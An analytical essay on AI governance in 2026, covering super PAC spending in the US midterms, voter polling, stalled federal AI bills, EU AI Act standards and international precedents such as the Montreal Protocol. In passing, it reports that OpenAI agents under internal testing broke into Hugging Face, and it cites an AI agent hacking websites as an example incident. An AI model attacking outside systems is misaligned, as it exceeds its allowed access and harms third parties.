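Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Each network backs candidates from both parties. The table combines donor information from Reuters with results from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit carried shortly after the election.

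| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Main donors** | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million to a related group), Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| **Midterm spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Candidates who won** | 41 | 10 |
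| **Spending per candidate backed** | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

Anthropic donated on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may make less difference than it seems, because a group that receives millions for policy advertising can save its other donations for campaigns.

Researcher Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political donations, found $79 million in super PAC spending on House and Senate races, while the two networks' figures total at least $117 million. The networks probably count other costs too, and Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which White's figure excludes.

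The side that wanted stricter rules spent more, according to the networks' own figures. In Olson's theory, rich donors like its backers can campaign on everyone else's behalf. But one of these backers is a frontier developer that competes directly with the company whose president financed the other side.

### Why 41 wins out of 48 prove little

A group can achieve almost any win rate by choosing which candidates to support. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance. It should expect about 39 of the 40 and 4 of the 8 to win, or 43 out of 48, even if its money doesn't change a single vote.

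*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White found that they won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

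Leading the Future seems to have followed the same strategy in the general election, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October, using federal records and independent race ratings, that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest exception was the more than $4 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". She lost a seat that her party usually wins easily.

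Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They included candidates who were supposed to favour stricter AI rules. A national swing towards the Democrats explains both networks' losses better than the candidates' views on AI.

Public First's record of 10 wins out of 17 is no better as a measure of influence, because it took more risks and should have expected more defeats. Its winning candidates include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, whom Bloomberg describes as an architect of Colorado's AI law. But Wiener was already well known in San Francisco and might have won without help.

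Spending on safe seats still has a purpose, because the winner will remember who helped, and a group that can get a meeting with dozens of members of Congress has a better chance of weakening a bill. But the politicians it supports don't have to take its side. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of its money, wants "federal guardrails".

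### The Bores primary

Opponents of strict rules had their clearest win on 23 June, when Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, finished second in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him.

Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, so his loss can't be explained simply by the industry outspending him. Voters might have preferred the winner, Micah Lasher, for many reasons. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on a safety bill. It did keep someone who already knew how to write such a bill out of Congress.

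White argued before the primary that a single junior member would have little effect on legislation and that the real purpose of the spending was to warn other candidates. Leading the Future only needed Bores to lose and other politicians to believe its spending was responsible.

The victory provoked a backlash. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to Greg Brockman's involvement, and he backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, about three times what the group had spent against Bores. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The attack also mobilised safety advocates, and the heavy advertising made Bores much better known. Even Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

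### What voters dislike and what they vote on

Americans were wary of AI before the Hugging Face attack. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters by phone and online between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and 57 per cent thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). On election day in November, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of the summer's incidents.

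These questions also aren't about rules. Someone who expects AI to do harm might want audits of developers, a ban on new data centres, or no action by a government they don't trust. The last group could be large. In a Fox News poll cited by FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* (2026), 63 per cent of voters had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, up from 59 per cent in 2023. The NBC poll found that voters didn't trust either party to handle AI well.

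People's opinions about AI don't show how much they care about it. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people through online panels. AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other in the past year. By November, 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

Some of that extraordinary apparent rise comes from the polling method. Voters who rank 39 issues have to weigh AI against the other 38, while voters asked about AI alone can call it a major factor and then say the same about the economy, healthcare and crime. In CNN's exit poll, voters had to choose a single top concern. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports early results in which 39 per cent chose the economy, 32 per cent democracy and 14 per cent immigration. Healthcare,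 foreign policy and crime made up the remaining 15 per cent, so either AI wasn't one of the options or almost nobody picked it.

Many of the 56 per cent were probably thinking mainly of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities, including most Republicans, would oppose one in their own community. Yet those Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so their opposition didn't decide their vote.

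Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without abandoning their party, and voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning changes. Many opponents of data centres would also accept them on the right terms. When Navigator Research tested replies to the argument that data centres create jobs, a promise to protect consumers and make technology companies pay their share did 40 points better than a call to slow or stop construction.

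Anger about data centres and concern about AI safety are somewhat related. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. But legislators can respond to anger about data centres without addressing safety. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the cost of powering data centres, but would not require developers to test their models.

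Politicians may still have become more afraid of voters than of donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of the industry's spending. This fits Culpepper's view that business loses influence as the public pays attention. It would explain why Leading the Future retreated to safe seats, and why dozens of Democrats ran against the technology industry and won. But voters who dislike AI companies may not notice whether a law requires audits every year or every three years.

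### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

A federal bill usually needs the approval of a committee, a majority in the House and 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Then the president has to sign it. Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance at each of these four stages, and that the stages don't affect one another. Its chance of becoming law is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

or about one in four. An opponent who halves the bill's chances at any one stage cuts this to 12 per cent. A supporter who makes one stage completely certain raises it only to 34 per cent. An industry that wants no federal law can therefore concentrate its money on the weakest stage, while supporters have to win everywhere.

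Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all support a safety bill in the new Congress, they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

But the opponents of strict rules also need Congress to pass a law, because only a federal statute can reliably override state laws. A preemption bill has to get through the same stages as a safety bill, and Republicans failed to pass a preemption bill in 2025 and 2026 even though they controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. Each year without a federal law gives states time to write more of their own. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom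 said in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

Deadlock in Washington spares developers federal duties but leaves every state free to add its own. This may be why developers also spend on state elections. Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google support another that focuses on California's legislature.

### Congress since the election

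The election changed the terms of the compromise before the new Congress had met. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would turn its ceiling on state laws into a floor, expand incident reporting, and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

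Safety groups would get most of what they asked for in June, but the new, stronger version could easily have a worse chance of passing. The industry has little reason to support it, since stricter state laws would still apply. Without Obernolte, Trahan might also lose the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

At a panel in Washington on 1 December, the two sides were a little closer than their slogans suggested. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, said that companies did not want preemption "for its own sake" but one consistent set of rules. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but called a three-year freeze on state laws "a lifetime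 in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports no agreement on how strict a national standard should be, and most of the cost to developers depends on that.

Democrats will also have to agree among themselves. Bernie Sanders and others want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, while Trahan would let it continue under supervision. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they want to keep the subject for themselves, an obstacle that does not depend on political spending. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents.

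### How much the money changed

So far, there is almost no data for the obvious test of political spending's effect, which is to compare how members of Congress voted with how much help they received. Neither chamber has voted on the FRONTIER Act. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote took place a month before Leading the Future launched, so it can't be used to measure the super PACs' effect.

Even a future vote will be hard to interpret, because groups give to candidates who already agree with them. If the members whom Leading the Future supported voted against a safety bill, they might well have done so without its money. Leading the Future also backed many candidates with no previous record on AI, and their votes would be better evidence. A researcher could compare them with the votes of members from similar districts who received nothing. It would also help to know whether anyone changed position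 after receiving support. Donalds did, but he moved away from the position his donors favored.

The absence of a federal law is also weak evidence that political spending blocks binding rules. Congress passed few laws of any kind before the midterms, and the White House opposed strict rules for reasons that may have had nothing to do with donations. Lobbyists could have helped keep AI bills off the calendar, but this is hard to confirm because a private meeting leaves at most a line in a quarterly filing.

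Trahan's change of mind on preemption has several possible explanations. In June, Carson's group was paying for advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Carson also co-founded Public First. Over the next five months, hundreds of state legislators objected to the ban, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Trahan's party won control of Congress. If the advertisements persuaded her, political spending helped to preserve binding rules.

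The effect of political spending is hardest to detect among people who kept quiet. Some candidates may have watched the Bores primary and decided to say nothing about AI, which campaign finance records would not show. Even if many did, they were not typical of the autumn campaign, when opposing the industry became a popular position and two candidates who had written state AI laws won seats in the House.

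## Do international bodies bind developers or weaken the rules?

By December 2026, no worldwide body could fine a frontier developer or stop it from releasing a model. Several such bodies had written standards, compared tests or held talks, but companies could ignore most of the results. Europe is the main exception, because the AI Act gives legal weight to standards written by private committees. Those committees have worked slowly, which has helped delay the law.

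### The committees behind the EU AI Act

The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what the Act's rules for high-risk systems mean in practice. The request covers Articles 9 to 15, which deal with subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

In a joint committee called JTC 21, experts draft the standards and national standards bodies vote on them. Trade unions and consumer groups can comment but have no vote. Around 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 committee members in January 2025 and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. The European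 Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the committee's transparency and its mix of experts.

Businesses have different interests, so a business majority on a committee doesn't prove that its standards are weak. A consultancy that sells compliance advice gains from detailed requirements, while a start-up would usually prefer short ones. But large companies can most easily spare staff for years of committee work, so the drafts probably reflect their experience most.

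Delay is a better documented problem. The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, since a small group is faster partly because fewer people can object.

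The first finished standard, EN 18286, describes the procedures a company needs to manage the quality of its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, almost 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards.

By then the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to unprepared national authorities as well as the late standards. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records, six days before most of those duties would have begun. Nobody has shown that companies on the committee worked slowly on purpose, but the missing standards gave legislators a reason to wait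 that was unrelated to whether the duties were too strict.

The Commission has kept control over what the committee produces. It reviews the substance of each standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, and only a cited standard gives a company the presumption of compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, though few will want to. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. If the committee fails, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but in 2026 the EU gave the committee more time.

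These standards cover high-risk systems, so they don't settle how a frontier developer must test a general-purpose model. The Commission itself organised the code of practice for that, and outside experts finished it in under a year. The code is less detailed than a set of technical standards, but the comparison suggests that a government that needs rules quickly does better to organise the drafting itself.

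### Worldwide standards from ISO and IEC

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Each participating country sends a delegation and has one vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the process as led by industry and based on consensus. The committee works on what its members propose, usually revises its standards only every five years, and sells most of them. Its early documents covered terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management for AI in general.

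Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. A private auditor can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Certification means a company has a working system for managing risk, but the standard sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so a certified company could still accept too much risk.

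The EU could have given ISO/IEC 42001 legal force, since its committee adopts international standards where they fit (CEN-CENELEC). In this case, the committee wrote a European standard, EN 18286, because the AI Act addresses harm to the people an AI system affects, while the ISO standard mainly helps an organisation manage its own objectives and risks.

Companies also choose between international bodies. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments have the votes, has tried to play a larger part in AI standards. Critics say its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have left. The criticism may be fair, but the departures are also consistent with venue shifting, because the companies moved from a body that governments control to ones that industry leads.

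### A treaty that lets governments choose

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they, or companies acting on their behalf, use AI. For all other companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

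Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the United States sought exemptions for private companies. The choice in the final text largely grants them. A government could probably argue that its existing consumer law and a few voluntary commitments were appropriate measures. A conference of member governments will review what each has done but can't impose fines.

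American resistance fits the prediction that governments that host leading developers guard their authority most closely. France is a better test because it gained a developer while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In 2022, France proposed that the Act cover general-purpose models. In June 2023 the new French developer Mistral raised €105 million, and late that year France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

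ChatGPT was also released between France's first position and its second, and it made every government think harder about the risks of AI and the money in it. Mistral may therefore not fully explain France's reversal. But most governments without a company like Mistral did not change position in the same way, and the final Act kept its rules for general-purpose models despite opposition from three of the EU's largest members.

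### Safety institutes and the United Nations

In 2023 and 2024 several governments created AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. The network was the most promising expert body for frontier safety because its members employed people who could evaluate a model, but governments gave it no authority. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, and each developer decides whether to give an institute access to its models.

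The institutes' aims have changed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A few months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was given a new task, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which include the governments of other network members. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name. The institutes still do testing, and the British one in particular still publishes serious work on dangerous capabilities.

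The Group of Seven, a forum of large democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Kraus quotes a former White House adviser who said it was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had already made to President Biden. That makes it a shallow agreement of the kind Downs and his colleagues described. The group's leaders did not use the word "safety" in their 2025 statement on AI.

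The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, summarises the evidence on AI without recommending policies. A yearly dialogue lets governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Neither may write binding rules or inspect anyone, and both exclude military AI. The United States still opposed the panel. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no.

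Opposing a panel that can only write reports is odd unless you expect the reports to lead to something else. The American government told the UN in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, but China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. China's proposal isn't evidence that it would accept foreign inspectors, because a host country can welcome an international body that it expects to influence, as the theory of delegation predicts.

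### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could do more than any other governments to constrain frontier developers because together they host nearly all the leading ones. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American export controls on chips. Four days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

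The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

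A government can only share incidents it knows about over a hotline. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need systems requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Without a federal reporting law, the US government might learn about such a break-in from the press.

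Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful, and neither side would give up much sovereignty, because neither would have to let the other test its models. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

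Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and on keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump returned with a promise of "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The promise was still a real change from his position in September.

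Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the most specific result, but it limits what governments do with AI and adds nothing to developers' duties. Neither government had publicly gone as far as OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who wants standards for slowing or stopping development.

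Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to stop. He could be right about a treaty that limits capabilities, but incident reporting is a much smaller commitment. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggested that the two countries start with standards for responding to incidents.

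### Why DuPont changed sides on the ozone layer

Companies have sometimes wanted an international rule more than their governments did. The best-known case is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, spent the next decade arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify strict limits. It also looked for substitutes but cut back this research around 1980, when new American rules began to seem unlikely.

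In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. An environmental group had sued the American government to make it regulate CFCs further. In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Invented numbers can illustrate DuPont's commercial reasons. Suppose a company earns 10 cents in profit on each kilogram of CFCs. A substitute would earn it 60 cents but costs customers four times as much, so almost nobody buys it while both are legal. If only the United States bans CFCs, foreign customers buy them from European producers. If every country bans them, customers need the substitute, and the company earns more than before as long as it sells more than a sixth as many kilograms.

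The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most European countries kept using them, so DuPont had good reason to fear another American law that left its European competitors alone. Historians disagree about how far ahead DuPont was with substitutes, and some think it mainly wanted protection from a national ban. In early March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify a complete phase-out. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel confirmed that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

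Under the Montreal Protocol, companies had little to gain by moving to countries that stayed outside it, because members could not buy CFCs from those countries or, after a few years, sell to them. Member governments also have an unusual power to speed up the cuts for a chemical the protocol already covers. A two-thirds majority, with some extra conditions, can bind every member without a new treaty. This let governments update the limits as the science changed, which they would also need to do under any treaty with a compute threshold.

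National governments punish companies that break the rules on CFCs, but atmospheric measurements help to detect violations. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Atmospheric measurements can't reveal a secret AI training run.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

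The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private factories. Companies have to declare certain chemicals that could be turned into weapons, and the inspectors check that the declarations are true. America's main chemical trade association helped design this system and then lobbied the Senate to approve the convention.

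Almost none of these companies made money from chemical weapons, so the ban itself cost them nothing, but their reputations were at risk. Iraq had made poison gas in the 1980s with materials and equipment from Western suppliers, and an inspector's report could help an honest company show that it was not one of those suppliers.

They also had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries that don't join. The American industry estimated, and told senators, that it could lose about $600 million in exports a year if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The potential losses enlarged Putnam's win-set by giving companies a reason to support joining.

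Trade secrets were the hard part, as they would be for AI. Companies took part in trial inspections during the negotiations, and governments agreed on "managed access", which lets a factory cover equipment or hide documents unrelated to the treaty as long as it satisfies the inspectors another way. OPCW inspectors have since made thousands of visits to industrial sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been much better at supervising companies than at restraining governments. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none did for at least the treaty's first 25 years. Countries have also limited these inspections to protect their own secrets. The American law that carries out the treaty lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Inspectors also could not stop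 Syria's government from using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013.

This history counts against the prediction that governments delegate standards first and inspection later. In this case, governments created the rules and the inspectors in the same treaty. They could do so because they had negotiated the details for more than a decade and the companies facing inspection were in favour.

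### Who grounds the plane

Governments accept ICAO's aviation standards because airliners have to land in other countries. The 1944 treaty confirms that every state controls its own airspace, but it requires states to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if these meet the common minimum. An airline can therefore serve 40 countries with one set of licences, and each of those countries can keep out airlines from places that fall below the minimum. The treaty does not cover military aircraft.

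In 2015, an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in how the Thai government supervised its airlines. ICAO could only publish the result, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The American regulator, the FAA, later made its own assessment and barred them from starting new services to the United States. The Thai government then reorganised its aviation authority. Other governments used ICAO's findings, much as Northland and Southland would have to use their monitor's.

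The arrangement can also work against powerful countries. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The FAA, which had certified the model, at first let it keep flying. China grounded it within about a day, the EU followed, and the United States gave in on the third day after the crash. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's certificate for years, but they could still disregard it without ICAO's permission.

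### How far the precedents fit AI

| | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Civil aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies could sell under the rule** | Substitutes, at higher prices | Nearly everything they already sold | Flights to more countries | The same models, if the rule only requires testing; fewer or later ones if it limits capabilities |
| **What outsiders can check** | Production, trade and the atmosphere | Factories, records and samples | Aircraft, licences and regulators | Large data centres and security, but a model's dangers only in part |
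| **Number of producers** | A few dozen | Thousands of plants | Few large aircraft makers, many airlines | A handful at the frontier, with more close behind |
| **Penalty for staying out** | Loss of trade in CFCs | Loss of trade in listed chemicals | Restricted routes | None so far |

The small number of frontier AI developers is an advantage, as is their dependence on large data centres and a few chip makers. The most serious difference is the lack of a substitute. Chemical companies accepted a ban on something they didn't want to make, and DuPont could sell its CFC customers something else. Frontier developers want to make more capable models, and a developer told not to build one has no equivalent product to offer, because capability is what its customers pay for.

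A rule requiring every developer to test and secure its models is closer to the successful cases. It leaves the product on the market, and developers that already pay for precautions would like their rivals to pay too. Companies might therefore support international rules of this kind, although they probably would not support a limit on capabilities.

Whether compliance can be verified also depends on the rule. Inspectors could check whether a data centre guards its model weights or whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they couldn't measure a model's danger the way a chemist tests a sample. Managed access would also be harder. A chemical company could often show inspectors what they needed to see while hiding its recipe, but in an AI laboratory the model they want to examine may be the company's most valuable secret.

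The United States could create a trade penalty fairly easily, since it already decides who may buy the best chips. It could, for example, allow sales only to countries that accept inspection of large data centres. At present it uses its export controls to stay ahead of China. Bessent's proposal in September kept those controls out of the safety talks, so neither side could trade chips for verification.

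### Europe's market as a substitute for a treaty

The EU can influence developers elsewhere without any international body. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It works best when companies depend on European customers and when making a separate product for Europe costs more than applying European rules everywhere.

Training a frontier model costs too much for a developer to train a separate one for Europe. If the AI Act makes a developer test a model and secure its weights, people in Brazil or Canada benefit from the same precautions. A developer that has written a risk assessment for Brussels can also reuse most of it for California. Rules that spread from one jurisdiction in this way have already created more binding duties for frontier developers than all the worldwide bodies combined.

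Europe's leverage over developers depends on how much its rules cost them. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, earns a fifth of it in Europe and keeps half of that fifth as profit. Leaving Europe would cost it $2 billion a year, so it should accept testing that costs $100 million. But if European rules delayed a release by three months and the developer waited everywhere, it could lose $5 billion in revenue, so it would do better to release the model elsewhere first. Companies already do this. In 2024, Meta withheld a new model from Europe because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

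Europe has even less power over models that developers use only internally, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The US government can also oppose foreign rules. According to Kraus, the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act, and in February 2025 the president ordered officials to plan tariffs in response to foreign measures that harm American companies. Europe has few frontier developers of its own and needs American models, so a long dispute would hurt it. The EU still kept its main obligations for general-purpose models, perhaps because most large developers had already agreed to follow the code.

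Companies have adapted to the EU's AI law faster than other governments have copied it. Japan passed an AI law that mainly promotes the technology, and some commentators consider South Korea's law far friendlier to innovation than the EU's. Europe can therefore set some of the rules for companies that sell there, but it can't make other countries enforce them.

### When delegation has bound companies

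International rules have bound companies when governments were already willing to enforce them through their own laws. CFC producers obeyed national production limits. Chemical companies admit foreign inspectors because their own governments' laws require it, and airlines meet common standards because regulators can stop them from landing. The EU's harmonised standards follow the same pattern, since a company that ignores them still has to satisfy the AI Act. The guidance from ISO, the safety institutes and the UN panel may well be good, but no government has promised to penalise a developer for ignoring it.

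Companies usually supported international rules after facing the threat of national regulation. DuPont feared an American law that wouldn't apply to its European rivals, and the chemical industry feared losing exports. OpenAI likewise called for international standards after the EU and several states had passed laws. The timing supports the idea that companies prefer a common rule once they can't avoid separate ones, though OpenAI's concern about faster AI research might explain its call just as well.

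Handing rules to an international body has weakened them in two ways. European standards arrived late, which helped to postpone the duties that depended on them, and the Council of Europe's treaty became looser on private companies because the largest host government wanted that. Bodies that produce only guidance have done less damage because they haven't replaced any rules. They would do more damage if governments accepted an international certificate instead of enforcing their own law. California, for instance, could learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that a developer is well organised, but not whether it had kept the promises in its safety framework.
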